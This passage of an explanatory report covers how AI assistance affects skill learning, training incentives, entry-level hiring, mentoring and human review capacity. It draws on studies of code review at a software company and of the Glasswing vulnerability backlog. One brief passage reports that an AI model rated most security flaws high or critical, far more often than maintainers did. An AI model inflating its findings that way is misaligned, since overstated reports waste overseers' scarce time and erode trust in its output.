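Other learners have done better after using AI, including on later tests. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI. Everyone then took a short test, and about a week later they took a longer test and wrote another essay, all without AI.

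Students without AI got 56.3 per cent of the first test right, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points. A week later the advantage was still 5.1 points, and the students who had been allowed AI also wrote clearer and more relevant essays. Some of the immediate gain may be due to cheating, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of that gain.

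The set-up probably helped, because students with and without AI spent almost the same time on the task, and those with AI used some of the time they saved on writing to read and search for information. At work, the graduate is more likely to use that time for her next task. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result holds study time constant and does not imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. The students were also learning facts and concepts, which is different from learning to fit a model or debug a program.

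Testing people too soon doesn't seem to explain why some trials find that AI harms learning and others don't. Contractor and Reyes cite two other trials with delayed tests, one on writing cover letters and one on modifying code, in which people who had used AI also did better. But Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework retained less.

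The best-known evidence of lasting gains at work is Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer-support agents. With an AI assistant, agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems, and novices gained most. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, notes that during outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before they had it. This finding is encouraging because the agents were doing their real jobs over a long period. But handling speed is a narrow measure, because an agent who has picked up good stock phrases from the assistant will be faster without it, whether or not she understands the customer's problem any better.

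Customer support may also be an unusually good place to learn from AI, because agents deal with similar problems all day and soon find out whether the customer is satisfied. The hospital's graduate makes a January forecast only once a year.

Results among junior lawyers were more mixed. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which practising patent lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not, but junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average. Juniors who had used AI were more likely than other juniors to score either well or poorly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. A firm that needs every junior to become competent can therefore have a serious problem even when AI's average effect is close to zero.

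The colonoscopy studies add little evidence on this question. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better while the AI was on, and the Japanese doctors who had started with low detection rates did not clearly improve at working without it.

### Does AI harm learning by replacing practice?

One explanation would reconcile most of these results: AI harms learning when it replaces the learner's own effort and helps when it supports that effort. Yao sets this out as a simple model. Skill z depends on practice effort e and AI use a:

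z = L(e, a), with L(0, a) = 0

Under the second condition, someone who makes no effort gains no skill, however much she uses AI. Yao also assumes that AI makes each hour of real practice more productive. Under these assumptions, two people can use AI equally heavily and produce equally good work with it, even though only one becomes skilled.

The model assumes the explanation is true, so Yao looked for signs of it in the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Because the records don't show who used AI, he inferred it from more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. He then compared ordinary users with those who had reached the finals of two elite contests that ban AI. People who rely on AI instead of practising should rarely get that far.

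Ordinary users whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved less. Practice that looked one standard deviation more AI-assisted went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, when the average gain was about 300. There was no clear relationship among the elite contestants. Among those who had started competing since AI coding tools appeared, a larger shift towards AI-style practice went with higher team scores in one of the AI-free contests, but this result rests on only 67 people and could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

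The pattern fits the explanation, but the evidence is weak. Practice had begun to change before ChatGPT was released, and it changed most on hard problems, where AI was least likely to help. The measure may therefore reflect something other than AI use. The contrast between the two groups also depends on which inactive users the analysis leaves out. Under the loosest exclusion rule, elite contestants whose practice looked AI-assisted also improved less. Yao calls the contrast suggestive and does not claim that AI caused it.

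In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured effort more directly. They had 124 adults solve puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of help, and then alone again. The helper was a simulated AI that was always right, and each request revealed the position of one object but slightly reduced the participant's score. The researchers deducted fewer points from some people to encourage them to ask more often.

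All three groups tended to improve. Between the first and last phases, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. The differences are in the expected order but could well be due to chance. By the end, people who'd had cheap help were as accurate as the others, but slower.

Wu and colleagues then examined how each person's change in ability related to what they did in the middle phase, adjusting for their initial ability. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. The number of times they asked made no detectable difference. Someone who thinks hard and then asks for three hints may therefore learn more than someone who immediately asks for one. But as with the Trio programmers, people chose when to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard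 to learn may have asked sooner.

The best available explanation is that AI replaces practice, but "practice" has to include thinking about a finished answer. The two Trio programmers with the highest scores had AI write the code first and thought about it afterwards. In the undergraduate experiment, students who had AI do the work for them wrote better essays at the time, but that advantage was gone a week later. They may still have learned something from the session, since their later test scores were somewhat higher than those of students without AI, though the difference could be chance. People can learn from a finished answer if they work out why it is right. AI makes that step easy to skip, and trainees under pressure to deliver have a strong reason to skip it.

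Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, because agents need even less human involvement, but they did not test this. The programmers in their study sometimes reread the instructions and rewrote their questions before sending them to the assistant. A trainee who receives a finished program from an agent never has to decide what to ask along the way.

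### Doing the job and supervising AI

Most of these studies, including those of the exams in Turkey, the fraction problems, the logic puzzles, the programming contests and the customer-support outages, measured whether people could do a task alone. Organisations need people with that ability to take over when an AI system is unavailable. The studies provide less direct evidence about whether a newcomer could challenge an AI system's output, because checking an answer is a different task from producing one.

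The Trio quiz comes closest to measuring the ability to challenge AI's work. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, which AI can now do, and focused on reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts, because people need these skills to oversee AI-written code. It is therefore worrying that the largest gap was in debugging. But the quiz pointed people to the faulty code, whereas a reviewer at work first has to suspect that something is wrong.

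The Turkish study gives some direct evidence on whether learners catch AI's mistakes while using it. Bastani and colleagues' estimates imply that, compared with having no AI, the ordinary chat tool raised practice scores by about 36 points out of 100 on problems that GPT-4 always got right and lowered them by about 9 points on problems where GPT-4 always made a reasoning error. The second figure is rough, but it suggests that students often accepted wrong answers on material their teacher had just reviewed.

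None of these experiments trained people with and without AI and then compared how well they reviewed a mixture of sound and faulty AI output. The claim that learning with AI produces poor supervisors is therefore an inference from the quiz and from the general link between practising a task and checking it well.

A newcomer who knows what she hasn't learned can at least ask a colleague to look at her work. The evidence on whether people know this is mixed. The students in Turkey who used the ordinary chat tool did not think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. The undergraduates who used AI judged its effect on their scores fairly accurately. The Trio programmers with AI reported learning less than those without it, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they had just struggled through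 a quiz on the subject, and a graduate whose AI-assisted forecasts keep passing review may never take such a quiz.

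## Will organisations go on producing experts?

The hospital's graduate can learn to forecast only if the hospital hires her and someone there takes the time to teach her. Employers have usually had good reason to do both, because beginners did useful work while they learned. AI can now do much of that work more cheaply, so a beginner is worth less to an employer.

### How junior work pays for training

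Most professional skills are general, meaning that a worker can take them to another employer. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that firms will not pay for training in such skills. Once a worker is trained, rivals will offer her a wage that reflects her skill, and a firm that has to match their offers gets no return on the training. As Singh and colleagues note, Becker concluded that trainees pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

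Junior jobs let organisations recover the cost of training people before they take their new skills elsewhere. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm, which can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews contracts at almost no cost, clients will have little reason to pay those rates, and the associate will have much less to offer in return for the time partners spend training her.

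The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo modelled this exchange and found that AI affects it in two opposing ways, as Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains. Because AI does the simplest tasks, juniors start on harder work and finish their training sooner, which leaves the partners less time to profit from them. But AI also makes a well-trained junior more productive and gives her more to learn, which can still make training her worthwhile.

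*Training in the Age of AI* compares the output of a fully trained graduate with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. In the model, if the graduate's output is more than e (about 2.72) times the novice's, training is always at least as profitable as it was before AI. So if the novice's work is worth £50,000 a year, the graduate's must be worth more than about £136,000. Below that threshold, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make it collapse. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, such as that juniors can't pay for training in cash or credibly promise to pay later. More generally, training is at risk when AI working alone improves faster than trained people working with AI.

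### When does keeping skill pay for itself?

Employers may also have to pay to maintain the skills their staff already have. Suppose an organisation has its analysts do some forecasts by hand so that they can take over when the AI fails. This costs £50,000 a year in lost output and raises the chance of recovering from a failure by 0.4. The yearly benefit is

failures per year × 0.4 × cost of each failure

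| AI failures | Yearly benefit | Benefit minus £50,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten a year, costing £20,000 each | £80,000 | +£30,000 |
| Two a year, costing £20,000 each | £16,000 | −£34,000 |
| Two a year at £20,000, plus a one-in-twenty chance each year of a failure costing £2 million | £56,000 | +£6,000 |

If each failure costs £20,000, the practice pays for itself only if the AI fails more than about six times a year. An organisation whose AI had become more reliable than that might sensibly stop paying for it. The practice would be worth paying for again if there were also a one-in-twenty chance each year of a £2 million failure, because this adds 0.05 × 0.4 × £2 million, or £40,000 a year, to the benefit.

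The manager who has to defend the spending may never see that benefit. There is a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten years will pass without a £2 million failure, and during that time the organisation will seem to be spending £50,000 a year to save £16,000. The calculation also assumes that the organisation bears the whole cost of a failure. If half of the £2 million fell on patients or customers, its benefit would drop to £36,000, so it would have a financial reason to abandon a practice that was still worthwhile for society.

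Staff turnover has a similar effect. With ten failures a year the benefit is £80,000, but if there is an even chance that the trained analysts will be working elsewhere when a failure happens, the employer's expected benefit falls to £40,000. It then loses £10,000 a year by keeping them in practice. The skill is as valuable as before if their new employers face similar failures, but half of its value goes to those employers. The analysts could cover the loss by accepting £10,000 less in total pay, as Becker's argument suggests, but fixed pay scales may rule this out.

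Instead of keeping its own experts, an employer might plan to hire one from outside after a failure. That works if somebody else has maintained the skill and few organisations need help at once. But organisations that rely on the same AI system may all need the same experts on the same day when it fails.

### Output now or skill later

In the example, practice always raises the chance of recovery by 0.4. In reality, people's ability to take over depends on how much they practise and how often the AI fails. Singh and colleagues include both factors in their model.

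A worker's skill, s, is the share of a standard workload that she completes correctly without AI. AI completes a share α when it is working. It fails with probability π, and the worker then does everything herself. The firm chooses h, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much of the work it routes through her. Expected output is

(1 − π)[α + δh(s − α)] + πs

where δ measures how much her involvement affects the result while the AI is working. The model concentrates on workers who are worse at the job than AI (s < α), so involving them always lowers output today. The reward comes later, through their skill, which in the next period is

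s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

Here γ is the rate at which skill fades when AI does the work, and φ is the rate at which the worker learns from being involved.

Her skill stays level when h = γ/(φπ + γ). Singh and colleagues use φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 in one illustration. With those values, the firm has to route 57 per cent of the work through her to maintain her skill if the AI fails 45 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent if it fails only 5 per cent of the time. The more reliable the AI, the more practice the firm must deliberately provide, much as Bainbridge argued about automated plants.

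The model has two periods. In the first, a firm whose staff can't leave decides how skilled it wants its fallback workers to be and involves each of them in the work just enough to reach that level, if they can. The least skilled get the most practice because they have the most to learn. The model also assumes that pay rises ever more steeply with skill, so bringing a weak worker up to standard is cheaper than making a good one better. In the second period, the firm has no future to prepare for, so it gives AI as much of the work as it can.

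The firm aims for a lower level of skill if it expects AI to fail less often in the second period. Its target stays the same if it expects AI to produce better work but fail just as often, because it needs human skill as a fallback only when AI fails.

### When staff can leave

Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. Both firms pay the same market wage for a given level of skill, so workers may prefer the one that will teach them more. This gives a firm a reason to involve staff even in the final period, because it helps with recruitment. But when a worker moves, the other firm benefits from skill that the first firm developed.

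Mobility reduces investment in skill, as Becker predicted, if workers care little about what a job will teach them. If they care a lot, firms may invest more, but in different people. Under some conditions, firms give the most practice to workers just below the AI's level, because involving them reduces output the least and extra skill raises their future pay the most. Beginners would lose out. The hospital might attract a good analyst by promising her challenging work, while AI did everything the graduate could have learned from.

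Mobility also changes how firms respond to better AI. They involve workers more as AI becomes more capable, given the model's assumption that people learn more from a system that is further ahead of them. Greater reliability can increase or reduce workers' involvement.

In one numerical example, the two firms start out identical, but one ends up involving its workers fully and the other not at all. The firm that does no training earns more per worker (7.732 against 7.465 in the model's units) because it later benefits from the other's training. This shows that free-riding can pay, but not that it usually does. The example assumes AI that fails 72 per cent of the time in the first period and 48 per cent in the second, far more often than most firms would tolerate.

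The model also leaves out deskilling among the best experts, because it assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill. It leaves out learning from colleagues too, because it assumes that workers do not affect one another's output or skill.

### Whom do newcomers learn from?

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents another model, in which learning from colleagues is central. Each person is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. A novice does routine work for one expert, absorbs that expert's tacit knowledge (the practical understanding that people can't fully write down), and becomes exactly as skilled as the expert. Because the best experts each teach more than one novice, good practice spreads and the economy grows.

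Some evidence suggests that mentors matter this much. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues, who found that younger engineers at a large American company got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues.

Novices in the model would pay a great deal to work for the best experts, but they have no savings, and they can't borrow because a lender couldn't verify or repossess what they learn. They can offer only their labour, and their wages can't fall below zero. When machines take over some of the routine work, the best experts need fewer novices. The displaced novices go to less skilled experts, learn less from them and later have less to teach.

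Suppose each expert used to take n novices and automation replaces Δ of them. After t generations, output with the new automation, divided by what output would have been without it, is

r^Δ × (1 − Δ/n)^(θ − 1) × (1 − Δ/n)^(θt)

where r is the productivity of machines relative to novices, and θ, between 0 and 1, is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are more common. The term r^Δ is the gain from having machines do the work better. The next term is a further gain, because displaced novices allow more experts to produce. The last term begins at 1 and shrinks with each generation, as good practice spreads more slowly.

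With the values Ide uses in an illustration (r = 2, n = 1.7, Δ = 0.5 and θ = 0.5), output immediately rises by 68 per cent, but growth falls from about 30 to 10 per cent per generation. By the third generation, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new automation, and by the fourth it is 16 per cent lower. Every novice has a job throughout, so training could get worse without any drop in the employment figures.

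Both models show how decisions that make sense for each firm can leave too little skill later. They differ on whether better AI would solve the problem. In Singh and colleagues' single-firm model, people's skill matters because AI fails, so a system that never failed would need no human fallback. In Ide's model, the machines never fail, but the loss arises because they do only routine work and still need an expert to direct them. If AI could also do the expert's part, a shortage of experts would matter much less for output. It is uncertain how far that will happen, and organisations have to decide years beforehand whether to train people.

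Ide's result also reverses if AI lets the best experts oversee enough extra work to take on more novices, or if AI creates enough valuable new tasks for novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but no one has yet systematically tracked where the displaced juniors go or whom they learn from.

### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

The most detailed evidence on entry-level jobs comes from the American payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise the latest revision of their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the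 most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the data show no widespread job losses.

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks. Employment has fallen among young workers in jobs that rely heavily on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and risen among experienced workers in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. This is roughly what we would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work.

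The gap could have other causes. Higher interest rates may have discouraged hiring, but the gap persists after adjusting for how exposed each occupation is to rate rises, and it kept growing well after rates peaked. Firms may also have hired too many young people during the pandemic and then cut back. But the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and the position of AI-exposed young workers relative to their peers had already returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022.

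Brynjolfsson and colleagues still do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring depend heavily on how the researchers set up the analysis.

Danish evidence gives more reason for doubt. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official employment records. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountancy, law and software development. Using chatbots had no detectable effect on workers' earnings or hours up to December 2024, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent.

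Employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others. If AI were replacing juniors, we would expect the largest cuts where employers had adopted it, so something else may explain the fall. AI could still be responsible if employers cut hiring in anticipation of using it, or if firms with AI took business from those without it, but the study doesn't show that either happened.

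Research by Hosseini and Lichtinger, which Ide cites, reached the opposite conclusion. Firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9 per cent relative to firms that did not, while senior employment was unaffected. The disagreement may come partly from how the researchers identified adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger inferred adoption from firms' job advertisements for people with AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this captures the use of general tools such as chatbots, and they surveyed workers directly, which seems the better measure.

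Results elsewhere in Europe are also mixed. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), an article for the French central bank, reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment at firms that use AI intensively has not differed significantly from that at other firms. *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) describes a study that found no solid evidence of displacement in Norway so far.

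AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American occupations, but nobody yet knows by how much. The Danish result is the best evidence that chatbots had little direct effect by the end of 2024. It can't rule out an effect from the more capable systems that firms have adopted since then, and the American gap has grown over that period.

Recent job advertisements suggest the same. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), entry-level postings on the recruitment site Indeed were 7.5 per cent lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7 per cent higher. People with more than ten years' experience were the largest group of applicants for the entry-level jobs. An employer that fills junior posts with experienced people gets good work immediately but trains no new experts.

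Organisations that hire fewer juniors may still have enough experts, because they may need fewer of them. But if an employer stops hiring beginners in 2026, then in 2036 it will have no one with ten years' experience whom it trained itself, and it can't quickly undo that effect if its forecast of AI progress proves wrong.

### What executives think

In a Boston Consulting Group survey reported in *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026), about half of business leaders said they were already observing deskilling, and more than 60 per cent expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. The skills they considered most important to long-term performance, such as judgement and framing problems, were the ones they thought most at risk.

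These are opinions, and the leaders may be repeating a worry they have read about rather than reporting something they have measured. BCG also sells advice on managing a workforce, so it has a commercial interest in companies believing they have this problem. But if the leaders are right, knowing about the problem won't be enough to solve it. A firm in Singh and colleagues' model knows exactly how much skill its workers will lose and may still decide that preventing the loss isn't worth the money.

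### Mentors who spend their time checking

Even when an organisation takes on beginners, AI can use up the time experts have to teach them. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source software under experienced mentors. Some newcomers later return as mentors. The researchers searched the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and analysed 15 relevant discussions containing 194 replies. In June and July 2026 they interviewed 15 mentors and administrators.

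Mentors used to judge newcomers by their work, but AI has made that work less informative. One mentor accepted an applicant whose proposal "looked correct", then found that the applicant couldn't use Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated answer. Some mentors responded by interviewing applicants live or looking at their record of past contributions, which took more time.

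Reviewing code also became more work. One mentor described submissions of 5,000 lines that contributors expected someone to review within two days. Another estimated that reviews took 20 to 30 per cent longer when a contributor disclosed using AI. Mentors also had to enforce rules about AI, which was especially hard when the rules depended on who or what had written the code. Rules requiring contributors to understand their code were easier to apply, because a mentor could ask a contributor to explain a decision and teach in the same conversation.

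AI also saved mentors time. It gave contributors quick feedback before a person looked at their code, and one mentor who used it for transcripts and summaries said that a few years earlier, mentoring would have been hard to fit in. The study doesn't show whether mentors gained or lost time overall, because the researchers did not measure mentors' hours. They also interviewed no newcomers, so the concern that newcomers learned less rests on the mentors' impressions. People with complaints may have been more likely to post on the mailing list. Three of the six authors work at Google, which runs the programme, though the findings do not flatter it.

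The study nevertheless suggests that Ide's model leaves out the time mentors need to teach. In the model, novices learn everything their mentor knows simply by working for them. In practice, mentors may have less time to teach if they spend the day checking code that its author doesn't understand. The mentors in the study had little obligation to continue, and one organisation withdrew from the programme because AI created more demands than the organisation could meet.

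## Can human review keep up with the volume of AI output?

The open-source mentors knew how to review code, but AI let newcomers submit more of it than the mentors had time to read. A shortage of time needs a different remedy from a shortage of skill. More training won't do much for an expert who has only five minutes to check each forecast, and extra hours will help only if the reviewer can recognise a bad one.

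### When more work arrives than people can check

Suppose the hospital starts using AI for staffing plans and supply orders as well as forecasts. Its analysts can properly check 120 outputs a week, at 20 minutes each, but the system now produces 200. If the analysts still spend 20 minutes on each, the queue grows by 80 outputs a week. After ten weeks 800 are waiting, and a new staffing plan waits nearly seven weeks, by which time it is useless. If they check all 200, each gets only 12 minutes. To keep the 20-minute checks without a growing queue, the hospital must let 80 outputs a week through unchecked or hire two-thirds more analysts.

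Managers may prefer the 12-minute check because no output waits for review and somebody has approved every one. How much harm this does depends on what the analysts stop checking. Leaving a table's layout unchecked matters little, but an analyst who no longer compares the forecast with past admissions will catch fewer errors.

To find out whether reviewers lack time or skill, a manager could plant known errors in two similar batches of work and give reviewers twice as long for one. If they catch more errors in that batch, they were short of time. If they don't, they probably lack skill or information. Giving the overflow to junior staff, who have the time but not the skill, can replace a shortage of time with a shortage of skill.

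### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that have become part of the product, normally after a colleague has reviewed them.

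One study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study attributes a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase reached all the developers at once in early 2026, and the study can't show how much of it was due to AI.

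Code review at the company changed a great deal because the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, while the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. If both increases are measured from about the same date, the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold.

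Careful review also got slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from the first work on the code to merging or closing. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays later shrank, but only because more changes skipped this kind of review. The company had let a queue form, reduced its checks and let some work through without a human check, all at the same time.

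*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. For contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", who seem to automate most heavily, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Their work was therefore already getting less review than other people's before coding agents were in use.

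### What a stable revert rate can miss

As human review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A rise in reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, would have suggested that more bad code was getting through. Developers also weren't much more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it may mean that some of the earlier review was unnecessary.

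Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. They often write a new fix instead, especially when later code depends on the faulty part. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and code that works but is hard to understand may cause no trouble until someone has to change it. If a fault takes a year to surface, code merged in April 2026 will look sound until April 2027.

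The number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at the usage levels of April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Some of those fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code and others old problems, but the researchers had no records to tell them apart. Code review also spreads knowledge among colleagues. A reviewer who approves code without comment may know less about it when it fails, and revert rates would not show that loss.

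The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on spending on AI tools and many new projects, so other firms may see smaller gains. It was still a useful place to study review, because its managers could tell from the number of merged changes that the target was being met, but not how much less attention people were giving each change.

### Much more code, somewhat more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced AI's effects from writing code to releasing software. They matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of their AI use. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes to code), by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain reached 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones.

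Finished work increased much less than the amount of code. MIT Sloan reports 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. Quartz (2026) reports 741 per cent more lines of code but 20 per cent more releases. Because the two sources give different figures for releases, the exact increase is less certain than the overall pattern.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for missing human work. To see what this implies, suppose AI work A and human work H both start at 1 and matter equally at first. In a standard production function with that elasticity, output is

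Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI work (A) rises by 180 per cent to 2.8 and human work (H) stays at 1, output rises by only 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26 per cent. If the organisation doubled its human work alongside the 180 per cent rise in AI work, output would reach 2.27 times its original level. These figures assume equal weights for illustration. If human work had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the maximum increase would be 71 per cent, but output would still be capped as long as human work stayed fixed.

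The gap between commits and releases doesn't measure a shortage of reviewers, because people also have to decide what to build, test it with users and prepare the release. Developers using AI may also save their work in more or larger pieces without getting proportionally more done. And some of the extra software may not be worth releasing, however quickly people review it. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

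The two studies are more consistent than their headline figures suggest. The company in the first study counted merged changes as output, and it could merge more by reviewing less. A release, however, has to pass through every remaining step, including those the organisation can't easily skip.

### The backlog of security flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports flaws to the maintainers who look after the code. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), published in Infosecurity Magazine, cites a critical analysis by the security firm VulnCheck. It found that by 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers.

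Anthropic publishes other figures that show more fully where the work is waiting. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them with the critics' numbers.

| Position on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |
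| Flaws marked as fixed in the ledger | 217 |

The rows count different things, and some reports reach maintainers without an outside check, so a row may not be a subset of the one above it. Even so, more than four-fifths of what the models found had not yet been checked by a person. Anthropic (2026) calls human checking "the rate limiting step". In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

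The ledger lists the reports Anthropic has sent and the status it has recorded for each, but it can't show how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix. The 217 are about 4 per cent of the flaws reported, and Anthropic's broader count of 629 is about 12 per cent. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the broader count includes any patch that arrived after the report. Someone else's report may therefore have prompted some of those patches. Anthropic also added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries after early September, and many maintainers had probably had less than the usual 90 days to respond. The ledger doesn't cover flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products.

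Slow record-keeping explains only part of the backlog. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws in about two months, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

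Poor reports use up the same scarce time as good ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 34 reports from Anthropic. He decided that 19 were not security flaws, rated six as low severity and had nine still to judge. Anthropic says that 94.2 per cent of findings are valid, but this figure covers only those that outside firms have checked. Its newer scanning service sends reports straight to maintainers who ask for them, so the checking falls to the people who know the code best but may have the least time.

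Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Anthropic's Claude rated the severity of 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3 per cent in those categories. With so many flaws rated as urgent, Claude's ratings do little to help a busy maintainer choose what to read first.

Software maintainers will soon have less time to review and fix the flaws Anthropic reports to them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for the more serious ones and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws reported from January 2027. Anthropic argues that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret for longer protects users less. That is a good reason to act faster, but it doesn't give maintainers more time to do the work. Anthropic promises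 to send a patch or other remedy where possible and to agree a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. It will also allow more time for flaws that people can't fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

Large companies can expand their capacity more easily than volunteers can. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes Microsoft as struggling to fix flaws fast enough.

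Better filtering helps too. Cornelißen's much smaller project checked each of its 120 findings and attached evidence before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent. He reported that figure himself and the project covers only 15 pieces of software, so it doesn't prove that the method would work at Anthropic's scale. But it suggests counting flaws repaired instead of flaws found. Both sides of the argument have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells data about security flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them.

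### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, machines can take over much of the checking. A mathematician or an AI writes a proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from accepted axioms and earlier results, so nobody has to trust the AI. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean* that the program relies on a small trusted core, and that other people can export a proof and check it independently.

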